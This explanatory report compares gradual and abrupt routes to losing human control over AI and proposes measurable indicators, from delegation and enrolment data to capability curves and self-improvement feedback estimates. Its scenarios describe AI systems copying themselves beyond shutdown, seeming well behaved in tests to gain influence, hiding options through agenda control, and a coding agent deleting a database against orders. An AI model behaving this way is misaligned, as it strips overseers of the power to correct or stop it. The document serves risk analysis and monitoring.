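# Telling gradual loss of control over AI from an abrupt capability jump: the measurable signs

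## Two ways of losing control, and what an indicator must do

Loss of control over AI means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems whose actions matter to them. Writers on AI risk describe two main routes to it. On the gradual route, people hand work and decisions to AI in many small steps, which add up until nobody can reverse them. On the abrupt route, AI capability rises too fast for people and institutions to respond. The routes call for different precautions, so it would help to know early whether either is under way. That requires measurements that differ between the two routes.

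As an example of gradual loss of control, suppose a regional electricity company lets an AI system schedule its repairs, with an engineer approving each one. The system does well, so the engineer moves to checking a weekly sample, then only the cases the system flags, and the company stops hiring schedulers. Eight years later, the board dislikes how the system spends the maintenance budget and finds that nobody on the staff can run the schedule by hand. Each step looked sensible when the company took it. If most firms and public offices end up in the same position, society has lost control, and nobody can identify the day it happened.

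For the abrupt route, suppose an AI company sets its models to work on improving their successors, and each version speeds up work on the next. Over one spring, the models go from useful assistants to systems far more capable than the people who check them. The company's safeguards and the laws were designed for the previous year's models. One of the new systems copies itself to outside computers, and nobody can shut it down by the time the regulator responds. At that point, hardly any firms or ministries depend on the system.

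Official definitions disagree about how much has to go wrong before something counts as loss of control. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, written by an international group of experts, requires more. Under its definition, AI systems must be outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, illustrate the difference with a real case in which a coding system wiped a company's live database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The European definition arguably covers this incident, but the expert report's does not, because people could still easily stop and replace the system afterwards. The incident is therefore better classed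 as a malfunction, though a worrying one.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, describe a shift in the literature from treating loss of control as a threshold event (a system is under control or it isn't) to treating it as a matter of degree, which varies in severity and in how long it takes. They adopt the graded view, and add that control belongs to the whole setting in which a model operates, including the people around it. This seems right for measurement, which then has to track the level of control over years, in offices as well as in laboratories, rather than watch for a single date when control is lost.

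### Where the distinction comes from

The idea of a slow catastrophe is older than current AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) traces it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 described a "whimper" in which evolutionary development wears away humanity's potential or its core values. For AI, the usual starting point is *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He thought failure would probably look different from the standard picture at the time, in which a powerful, malicious system takes its makers by surprise. He described his alternative in two parts.

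In the first part, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", machine learning makes society much better at pursuing whatever is easy to measure. Police forces drive down reported crime, which is easier than preventing crime, and companies raise profits by manipulating customers. People notice and fix the measures for a while, until the fixes get too complicated for them. In the second part, "going out with a bang", training also produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. These systems behave well as long as good behaviour earns them more influence, and stop once people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation.

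In the essay, the bang comes at the end of a long handover, so the whimper and the bang can't be read as the gradual and abrupt routes. Christiano describes "a rapid phase transition" out of the world described in the first part, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few automated systems go wrong and set off others. He treats fast growth in capability separately, as a risk factor that makes both parts worse. If growth is fast enough, he writes, events look more like the standard picture, with the same problems playing out inside one AI laboratory.

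Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) sets out the contrast in philosophical terms. The "decisive" hypothesis concerns abrupt, large-scale events caused by a superintelligent system. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In the paper's example, set in 2040, years of deepfakes, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and job losses have worn down trust and stability. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents, markets crash, riots spread and regional conflicts grow into wars. This collapse is also sudden, and what builds up before it is mostly damage rather than the delegated work that mostly builds up on the gradual route. The two ideas still partly overlap, because a weakened society would find it harder to take decisions back from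 AI, whatever had weakened it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that steady improvement in AI is enough for people to lose control, without a jump in capability or a coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need their labour, and that need would fade as AI improves. People might stay rich for a long time while their influence over events shrinks. If they are right, economic growth and household income would be poor warning signs, since both could look healthy throughout.

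The International AI Safety Report separates "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate decisions until oversight becomes impractical, from "active" loss of control, in which AI systems work around or resist oversight. Research that tests for danger signs has so far concentrated on the active kind. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 empirical studies of models available up to mid-2025 and left the passive kind out of scope. They judged that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality of the evidence and not a probability. Stix and colleagues likewise excluded human disempowerment from their comparison of published scenarios because they considered it too uncertain for their method. Active loss of control can also be gradual, so this distinction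 doesn't match the one between abrupt and gradual loss. Christiano's influence-seekers, for example, actively resist control after years of handover.

### Two speeds and four combinations

AI capability can grow quickly while people lose influence slowly, or the reverse. Separating these two speeds clears up much of the confusion.

| Growth in capability | Loss of human influence | What it could look like |
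|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Slow | Human work, votes and judgement count for a little less each year |
| Smooth | Sudden | Automation spreads for years, then a crisis makes many systems fail or turn at once |
| Jump | Slow | A far stronger model appears within weeks, and institutions take years to hand their work to it |
| Jump | Sudden | A system outruns its developers within months, before anyone can respond |

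Smooth growth with a sudden loss of control is the combination most likely to mislead an observer. There is a small precedent in finance. On 6 May 2010, US share indices plunged and recovered within half an hour, temporarily wiping out almost a trillion dollars of market value. Investigators traced the fall to one very large order in stock-index futures and subsequent selling by high-frequency algorithms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses this "Flash Crash" as an analogy for gradual loss of control, because the market collapsed in minutes but the move to automated trading had taken years. The crash did not require any sudden improvement in the algorithms. Tracking the share of trading done by software might therefore have given some warning, but tracking the software's capabilities would not have. The analogy is limited because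 prices recovered and people kept control of the exchanges.

An abrupt jump in capability followed by a slow loss of control gets less attention. Organisations need time to rebuild their work around a new tool, and some never do. An alarm tied to capability would sound, and then little would happen for several years, which could persuade people that the alarm had been false even as they gradually lost influence. Because either route can end dramatically, the difference between them is what removed people's ability to respond, which is accumulated handover on the gradual route and the speed of capability growth on the abrupt one.

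Some doubt that the slow version would last long enough to matter. In the discussion under the 2019 essay, Christiano expected dangerous AI to arrive only shortly before an explosion of technological growth, so the whimper "could be pretty brief" to an onlooker. Christiano still thought the period deserved attention because it held the last chances to change the outcome. Carl Shulman argued later in the same exchange that halfway states are unstable, because people who still have reasonably well-aligned AI will use it to repair the damage, while people who have lost the power to repair it will go on to lose nearly everything else. Kulveit and colleagues picture a longer process, in which competition keeps pushing firms and states to replace people, and those who resist fall behind. The disagreement depends on whether people would use good AI tools to reverse a trend that profits them in the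 short run. Nobody has evidence that settles this, and the answer greatly affects how much time a warning would leave.

The two routes can also occur together. Wei Dai, another participant in that discussion, imagined countries that let a single AI run their whole economy to keep up with rivals, until it gains a decisive advantage over humanity and turns on it. In that scenario, the AI uses its capability to exploit a position it gained through handover. Each route can also contribute to the other earlier on. When an AI company delegates research to its models, it transfers work as in the gradual route, and if that research speeds up the development of better models, the transfer also helps produce a jump. So there are four possibilities to weigh: neither route, the gradual one alone, the abrupt one alone, or both.

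### What makes an indicator useful

An indicator is a quantity that people can measure repeatedly and whose value changes how likely each route is. The size of that change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how probable an observation is under one route divided by how probable it is under the other. To update, one multiplies the odds held before the observation by the ratio:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

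To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose exactly one of the two routes is under way and each is equally likely. A sign appears that has probability 0.6 under the abrupt route and 0.5 under the gradual one. The ratio is 1.2, so the odds move from 1:1 to 1.2:1 and the probability of the abrupt route rises only from 50% to about 55%. If the sign had probability 0.1 under the gradual route instead, the ratio would be 6 and the probability of the abrupt route would rise to about 86%. The sign is equally likely under the abrupt route in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how likely it is under the gradual one. A striking graph can therefore be nearly worthless as evidence about the route if it is almost as likely under either.

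The absence of a sign is also evidence, though usually weaker. The sharper sign has a 0.4 probability of not appearing on the abrupt route and 0.9 on the gradual one, so if it doesn't appear, the probability of the abrupt route falls to about 31%. *What failure looks like* gives a reason to be careful about taking reassurance from a missing sign: a society that is good at catching small failures may never get a medium-sized one as a warning.

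Once we drop the assumption that exactly one route is under way, there are four possibilities: neither route, only the gradual one, only the abrupt one, or both. Suppose each starts with a probability of 25%, and the sharper sign has a probability of 0.6 whenever the abrupt route is under way and 0.1 whenever it is not. After the sign appears, the probability that the abrupt route is under way is again about 86%, while the probability that the gradual route is under way remains 50%. On these assumptions, strong evidence for a jump is not evidence against a slow handover, so a government that stopped watching delegation in response to the jump would be making an error.

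Other signs help distinguish danger from safety but not one route from the other. Suppose an observation has probability 0.6 under either route or both, and 0.1 under neither. If the four cases again start at 25% each, the probability of each route rises from 50% to about 63%. Such an indicator is useful as a general alarm but doesn't help in choosing between responses. Heavy use of AI may not even work as a general alarm, since a prosperous, well-run society would also use AI heavily. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open question how to tell AI that strengthens people from AI that displaces their influence.

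These probabilities are hard to estimate. Bollinger and colleagues note that there is no confirmed real case of loss of control on which to test their methods, so nobody can count how often a sign came first. The figures have to come from models, analogies and judgement, which leaves wide ranges. If the 0.1 in the example could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4, the probability of the abrupt route could be anywhere from 60% to 86%. Adding more indicators helps only modestly. Three signs with a ratio of 1.2 each would raise the probability of the abrupt route to about 63%, but only if they are independent given the route, and three test scores from the same model provide mostly the same information.

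A clear indicator can still come too late. An indicator's lead time is the time between its signal and the last point at which a response would work. In the Flash Crash, falling prices were an unmistakable signal with a lead time of minutes, while the spread of automated trading was a vague one with a lead time of years. This trade-off between clarity and lead time is probably common. The lead time needed depends on the remedy. A company can halt a training run quickly if it chooses to, so two years' warning would be ample, but the same warning would be useless for a profession that has stopped training juniors and may need a decade to recover.

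Chin compares the sudden route to the military coup in Chile in September 1973, which shows that observers can also miss the danger by tracking the wrong thing. The governing coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36% in 1970 to 44% in March 1973, six months before the army overthrew it. Anyone tracking electoral support would have seen the government getting stronger, but the outcome depended on the officers' loyalty, and the plotters had every reason to hide their disloyalty.

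Hidden intentions are one reason an indicator must also resist gaming. People game measures once something depends on them. For example, a firm that must report how many decisions AI makes alone can have an employee click "approve" on all of them. AI systems may game measures too. Christiano argues that if society gives more influence to systems that seem well behaved in tests, seeming well behaved becomes the best strategy for a system that wants influence, and that careless testing makes the problem worse. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for strategic deception by AI models as only "weakly plausible", citing doubts about whether the experiments show real deception or patterns produced by artificial prompts. Even so, it seems prudent to give more weight to measurements that neither the firm nor the model can easily stage. One candidate is an unannounced drill of fallback capacity, meaning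 people's ability to take a task back from AI within a stated time and at a stated quality.

### Three measures of capability

Most of the long-running data are about what AI models can do, and three measures recur. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for which the research group Epoch AI fits a single score for each model to its results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. This puts old and new models on one scale even where they took different tests. The AI company Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI.

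A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The evaluator METR estimates it by timing people on a set of tasks, running models on the same tasks, and finding the task length at which a model's success rate crosses 50%.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model, which has been trained only to predict text, predicts text it has not seen. Developers can track it without writing new tests as models improve, but there is no simple way to tell from a given fall in loss what new tasks the model can do.

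## What models of each route predict we would see first

If control is lost gradually, all three capability measures could follow their old trends throughout. Models of this route suggest what else would change first.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies, cultures and states mostly give people a good part of what they want. This is partly because people influence these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

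In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. The two figures are connected because most people need to work to afford what they buy. If AI does the work more cheaply, that income goes to whoever owns the AI. Households then have less to spend, and firms have less reason to make what households want.

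In this account, training places and course enrolments would fall early, while people still did most of the work. Firms and students stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, which can happen well before AI can do the job. The resulting shortage of skilled people would make the handover more likely. Wages could be a misleading sign. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection in which wages rise in the first years of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete.

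The argument about states has the same form. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and this need has pushed them to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which gets its income from oil or similar sources and can ignore its citizens. Norway was a settled democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so such income need not undo rights that people already hold. However, Norway still needs its citizens to teach, police and pay income tax, while the argument concerns a state that needs them for none of this.

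Culture is the most speculative case. Harmful ideologies have so far depended on human followers, and those that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. This limit on the damage weakens if AI systems produce, pass on and consume much of a society's culture.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of the three systems to correct another can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every household an income. Households are now secure, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If this is right, people's economic role should shrink first, and governments should then become less responsive to them. A country where paid work shrank for a decade and government stayed just as responsive would be evidence against the model. The model has no equations and gives no dates, so it predicts the direction of these changes but very little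 about their speed.

### Counting who can settle a decision

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux of RAND, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A decisive coalition is a group that can settle an outcome if its members agree. It is minimal if it loses that power when any one member leaves. The model comes closer to a measurement by tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

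A simple example is a committee of five that decides by majority. Any three members can settle a vote, and there are ten ways to choose three from five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions. In this example, AI systems take over the seats one at a time.

| Seats held by AI | Minimal coalitions with only humans | Minimal coalitions with only AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
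| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 |

After the second replacement, people still hold a majority, but they can decide a vote on their own only if all three agree. If the two AI members run on the same model and always vote together, they need only one human to vote with them to win. Most of the loss of control in this example happens before the humans are outnumbered, so a rule that only required a human majority would not be broken until after most of the loss.

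Moon and Boudreaux call this pathway AI enfranchisement. They describe two others: disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions, and agenda control, in which an AI system chooses which options people see. Agenda control is the hardest to detect. If five people keep their seats but an AI system reduces forty proposals to three, the committee still has ten all-human coalitions, and anyone counting seats would report no change. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this mechanism "practically invisible", since people never learn about the options the system left out.

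In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not be able to leave this state. The AI systems in control would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be slow and expensive. A small human junta that decided everything would also meet the formal definition, so identifying a loss of control to AI depends as much on who is in the coalition as on whether it is the only one.

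In both models, the first changes are that fewer people train for certain work and people have power over fewer decisions. Neither model shows how close a society is to the point of no return.

### Whether tipping-point signals would help

Ecologists and climate scientists have a general theory of the early signs of a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a system moves by itself into a different state. As a system approaches one, its fluctuations grow larger and last longer. *Unifying deterministic and stochastic ecological dynamics via a landscape-flux approach* (2021) explains this effect, which is usually called critical slowing down. The system behaves like a ball in a bowl. If the bowl is deep, a nudged ball soon rolls back to the middle. As the bowl gets flatter, the ball takes longer to return, so the effect of one nudge hasn't worn off when the next one comes.

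Suppose a quantity's distance from its normal value each month equals a fraction *a* of last month's distance plus a random shock with a variance of 1. The fraction *a* is the autocorrelation, or how closely each month resembles the one before. The variance of the series is 1/(1 − *a*²). When *a* is 0.5, a disturbance takes one month to shrink by half, and the variance is 1.3. When *a* is 0.9, it takes 6.6 months, and the variance is 5.3. An observer who saw both the recovery time and the variance rising could suspect that a threshold was near without knowing where it was. *From Social Data Mining to Forecasting Socio-Economic Crisis* (2010) proposes using slow recovery and large fluctuations to anticipate social and economic crises.

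Social systems that use AI could well have tipping points. *A dynamic systems approach to harness the potential of social tipping* (2023) lists four attributes of a tipping point: alternative stable states, nonlinearity, positive feedback and limited reversibility. An office that has lost its skilled staff and can no longer train new ones plausibly has all four. Researchers at MIT have built a model in which very accurate AI gives people less reason to learn things for themselves. That learning maintains the general knowledge everyone draws on, which has a critical threshold. In this model, AI leaves people better off when it is moderately accurate but does more harm than good when it is very accurate.

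Even near a tipping point, however, these warning signs depend on conditions changing slowly compared with the time the system takes to recover. *Action Functional as an Early Warning Indicator* (2024) cites a 2012 paper by Peter Ashwin and colleagues that distinguishes three kinds of tipping in the climate: conditions drift slowly past a threshold, a random shock knocks the system over, or conditions change faster than the system can adapt. Critical slowing down is a sign of the first kind. AI models improve within months, while a profession may need years to adjust, which looks more like the third kind. Institutions may therefore fail without first showing these warning signs.

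Detecting a rise in autocorrelation also takes a lot of data. Suppose an agency records something every quarter for ten years, and autocorrelation rises from 0.5 in the first five years to 0.7 in the next five. With 20 observations in each half, the standard error of the difference is about 0.25, which is larger than the difference itself, so the agency couldn't tell the rise from noise. Borrowing a threshold from elsewhere wouldn't help much either, because the same event could have ten different outcomes in ten similar societies, according to *Social tipping processes for sustainability* (2020).

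Automation may even push one of the signs, variance, in the wrong direction. A good AI scheduler keeps repair times steady, so the variance in the service falls and the data managers watch would look healthier, even as staff become less able to run the service without the scheduler. The part of the theory worth keeping is its attention to recovery. A drill in which staff work without the scheduler would test that directly.

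### A simple model of the feedback loop

Models of the abrupt route usually begin with the AI R&D feedback loop, in which AI improves the research that produces better AI. The loop can get stronger or weaker with each cycle, so its existence doesn't establish its growth rate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a model that scores better on general tests may be no better at the research that limits the pace of development, and that more research doesn't always produce better systems.

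A single number can represent the strength of the loop. Let *A* stand for the capability of AI, and suppose that

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^*k*

where *c* is a constant. Better AI contributes more to research, which raises *k*. New ideas also get harder to find once researchers have used the easy ones, which lowers it. If AI's help outruns the rising difficulty, *k* is positive and growth speeds up. If the difficulty wins, *k* is negative and growth slows down, even though AI is still helping.

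Under this formula, each doubling of *A* takes 2^(−*k*) times as long as the one before. With *k* = 0.2, the factor is 0.87, so if the first doubling takes 4 months, the second takes about 3.5 and the third about 3. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 4/(1 − 0.87), or about 31 months, at which point the formula gives infinite capability. That is impossible, so some limit missing from the formula must have taken over by then. With *k* = −0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, and the formula gives no date at which capability becomes infinite.

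| *k* | First three doublings (months) | Doublings in year 1 | Doublings in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.0, 3.5, 3.0 | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| 0 | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| −0.2 | 4.0, 4.6, 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

The three cases look much alike in the first year but entirely different in the second. This makes early warning difficult and direct estimates of *k* valuable.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives the same three regimes from a more detailed model and tries to estimate whether the loop sustains itself. In its data, multiplying effective computing power by about 2.7 adds around 6.5 points to a model's ECI score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must raise research output by about the same factor, or roughly 15% per point. The paper compares this threshold with the productivity gains engineers have reported.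 Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Engineers at Anthropic later reported a fourfold gain. That figure is probably too high, but even so it amounts to 9% per point over the 16 points, which is below the threshold. Research output would have had to rise about ninefold to reach it.

An average over 16 points can hide a stronger effect in the latest ones, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing. They published their estimate in September 2026, before METR's report on Anthropic, so it doesn't include the strongest evidence for acceleration.

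*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a reason why *k* might stay low. It distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work AI gets out of each unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, research still has to wait for people to do the remaining tasks, while improving only capability spreads a fixed stock of chips over more tasks. Progress therefore follows whichever improves more slowly, and it accelerates only if both have a return above 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling.

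Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with ranges wide enough for either to fall below 1. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of simulations over these ranges. The efficiency estimate is barely above the threshold of 1 and corresponds, in suitable units, to a *k* of about 0.07. Starting again from a 4-month doubling, the finite total would then be about seven years, compared with 31 months in the example above. Seven years might be long enough for institutions to respond, so self-sustaining acceleration doesn't by itself imply the abrupt route.

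### Davidson's three stages and the dispute over computing power

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, divides the loop into three stages, which makes the disagreements easier to locate. First, AI systems with higher ECI scores provide more research labour. Second, more labour raises the total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments. Third, more effort produces systems with higher scores.

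The strength of the AI research feedback loop is the product of three ratios. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each doubling of capability brings 2.5 doublings of research labour, each doubling of labour brings half a doubling of total research effort, and each doubling of effort brings 0.9 of a doubling of capability. The product is 1.125, so progress accelerates. If each doubling of labour brings only 0.3 of a doubling of effort, because researchers are waiting for chips, the product falls to 0.675 and progress slows down, even if AI is an excellent researcher.

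Davidson thinks METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace shows that the first stage is much stronger than expected, but it changes Davidson's view of the other two stages only slightly. The finding matters even to someone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up. If labour did not increase much and progress still doubled, each unit of effort must have produced more, which points to a stronger third stage. Only a surge in hiring or in computing power for experiments could explain the doubling without supporting either conclusion.

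Most of the remaining argument is about the second stage. AI research relies on experiments, which need chips. If labour and computing power are complements, like drivers and lorries, adding more of one without the other soon stops helping, but if they are substitutes, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily research labour and computing power can replace each other. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, so firms that could easily substitute one for the other should have bought far more chips per employee. They did, and the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, well above the value of 1 that separates substitutes from complements. But the largest training runs also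 grew, so an experiment near the frontier required more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing power, the estimate dropped to about zero, which means that extra labour without extra experiments achieves nothing.

An explosion is plausible if the inputs are substitutes, but if they are complements it requires ideas to become easier to find as the field advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. They do not claim to know which result is right. They had only 27 observations, and they assumed that research used one-third as much computing power as training in every company and every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. A different ratio would not undermine the results if it had stayed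 constant, but such a large discrepancy suggests that nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which predates METR's report, makes the case against a tight bottleneck. Economists often describe complements with a formula in which a parameter, ρ, sets how much a shortage of one input holds back the other. When ρ is negative, adding labour alone can speed up progress only to a fixed maximum. If labour and computing power start with equal weight, that maximum is 2^(−1/ρ) times the present speed.

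| ρ | Maximum speed with unlimited labour and fixed computing power |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.15 | 102 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |

Epoch AI based its argument on a study of American manufacturing, which implies a ρ of about −0.4 and a maximum of roughly six times today's speed. Forethought replies that factory estimates describe the effect of adding workers, while AI research would also get smarter and faster ones. Better algorithms also let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. Over the past decade, the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near the frontier, yet progress did not slow down. The formula also oddly implies that, with ρ at −0.5, a laboratory with 1950s computers could never have become more than four times faster, whatever hardware it received.

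These are good reasons to doubt the low maximums, but they don't establish a high one. The note's most likely range for ρ is −0.2 to 0, and it gives a 10% to 40% probability that effective training computing power could grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. METR's finding has since narrowed the dispute slightly. An earlier version of Davidson's post said the finding "rules out strong 'bottleneck' views". The revised version, six days later, says only that it counts against the most extreme one, because a doubled pace is compatible with a maximum several times higher than today's. It also remains possible that many new algorithms help only in larger training runs, in which case progress would stall without more chips, however many ideas AI produced.

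### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If computing power limits progress even partly, then AI must be helping researchers much more than the overall pace suggests. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates this uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a human researcher's output. Ajeya Cotra is a METR researcher who did not take part in the study of Anthropic.

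In this calculation, capability depends on training computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. The total has now doubled to four, but computing power still contributes one, so algorithms must contribute three, which is triple their earlier rate. If algorithms used to account for two-thirds of the total, their progress has sped up by a factor of 2.5 instead. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and about AI's part in it.

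Discovering algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so research effort is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power for experiments. If computing power stays on its old path, doubling research effort takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, so the uplift at the start of the faster period is four to nine.

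The last step raises the figure again, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and each further improvement then takes more work. The human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep increasing to make up the difference. Cotra guesses that after several months the uplift would be about tenfold, close to what Anthropic's own staff report. That would be like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, since they would get in each other's way.

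The estimated uplift is sensitive to the assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour's weight in research is a third rather than a half, the uplift is the cube of the speed-up in algorithms, and the range of four to nine becomes eight to 27. But if AI caused only half of the extra pace, the factor of three for algorithms becomes two, and the starting uplift falls from nine to four. Cotra's calculation can't show that AI caused the acceleration, because it assumes this. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa uses a different starting point and gets a more modest figure. He argues that the eightfold rise in code merged per contributor at Anthropic implies an uplift of more than two from coding agents alone.

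A tenfold uplift wouldn't by itself show that an explosion is under way, because the size of the uplift doesn't settle the sign of *k*, although Cotra warns that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. On Cotra's assumption of equal weights, ten times the labour amounts to about 3.2 times the research effort. Spread over the 16 ECI points that Cunningham and colleagues considered, this is around 7% per point, and current models have gained more than 16 points. So even a tenfold uplift could leave the average return below the 15% threshold. It now matters whether the most recent points returned more than the average, and we can't tell that from the published figures.

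### What each model would look like in the data

The models predict different capability curves over time. These are easiest to compare on a scale like the ECI, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line.

| Pattern | What would produce it | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Capability jumps to a higher line, then resumes its old slope | A one-off improvement, or AI help with only part of the research | Little lasting acceleration |
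| The slope rises once and stays there | Research inputs, or AI's uplift, growing steadily faster than before | Faster progress without a runaway loop |
| The slope keeps rising | A positive *k* | The abrupt route, if the rise outpaces people's response |
| Capability keeps its old slope while people's influence falls | Handover of work and decisions | The gradual route |

A level shift can look like an explosion at first. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even making that process free would only halve the total cost. Progress would be rapid until that gain was exhausted, and then the other process would limit it. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", because AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check. Capability in programming and mathematics could therefore accelerate for a while without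 a similar change in other work, and an index based largely on programming and mathematics tests would exaggerate the general trend.

A slope that rises to a new level and stays there while hiring and computing power follow their old trends implies that AI's contribution is still rising. Ideas get harder to find, so progress can hold a doubled pace for years only if some input keeps growing faster than it used to. If AI's uplift rose to ten and stopped there, progress would speed up only for a time, and the slope would gradually fall back.

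Policymakers most need to tell the second and third patterns apart, but these are also the most alike at first. In the worked example, a positive *k* of 0.2 produces 3.5 doublings in the first year, while constant growth produces 3. If the measurement has a standard error of half a doubling, an observation of 3.5 is only about 1.6 times as likely under acceleration as under constant growth. By month 18, the predictions are 6.3 and 4.5 doublings, and an observation of 6.3 would be hundreds of times as likely under acceleration. The formula reaches its limit 13 months later. Real data would be less clear, because nobody knows in advance when the loop began or how long its first doubling took. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a sensible test for this situation, fitting straight and accelerating curves to past scores and comparing how well each predicts scores left out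 of the fit.

A software intelligence explosion could also be modest enough to look like a steeper trend. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden forecast a 60% chance that one would fit more than three years of progress into a single year, and only a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten. Three years of progress in one might leave regulators far behind or only strain them, depending on how quickly they could act before the explosion.

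Detecting the fourth pattern requires records of what people still decide and what they could still do without AI, because no capability series can reveal it. Such records include enrolments in threatened professions, the membership of decisive groups and the time staff need to take a task back. They matter under the other three patterns too, since a handover can accompany any of them. A handover can also strengthen the loop, because when firms give more of their work to AI, the revenue pays for more chips, which eases a bottleneck that might otherwise have held capability back.

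## Jumps and bends in capability measurements

A one-off jump, a lasting rise in slope and a slope that keeps rising look much alike in a short record. To distinguish them, analysts fit several curves to the same scores. A straight line represents steady progress. A broken line lets the slope change at one date, the breakpoint, which the fitting procedure chooses. Quadratic and exponential curves let the slope rise continuously, and a hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, as the feedback formula does when *k* is positive. A curve with more adjustable parameters usually fits past scores more closely even if it is wrong, so a close fit is weak evidence that the curve is right. A fairer test is to fit each curve to the early scores only and see which comes nearest to the later ones.

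### Epoch AI's search for a bend

Epoch AI ran this test in April 2026 with eight curves and four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the coding test WeirdML V2. The researchers repeated it with one more observation each time and ranked the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. Then they dropped observations one at a time or in blocks to see whether a small change in the data would change which curve ranked first.

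On three of the four measures, progress from 2023 onwards sped up rather than following a single straight line. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast. A jump followed by a steeper but constant slope can occur without a runaway loop. But several accelerating curves also predicted each measure well, so the test doesn't rule out a loop.

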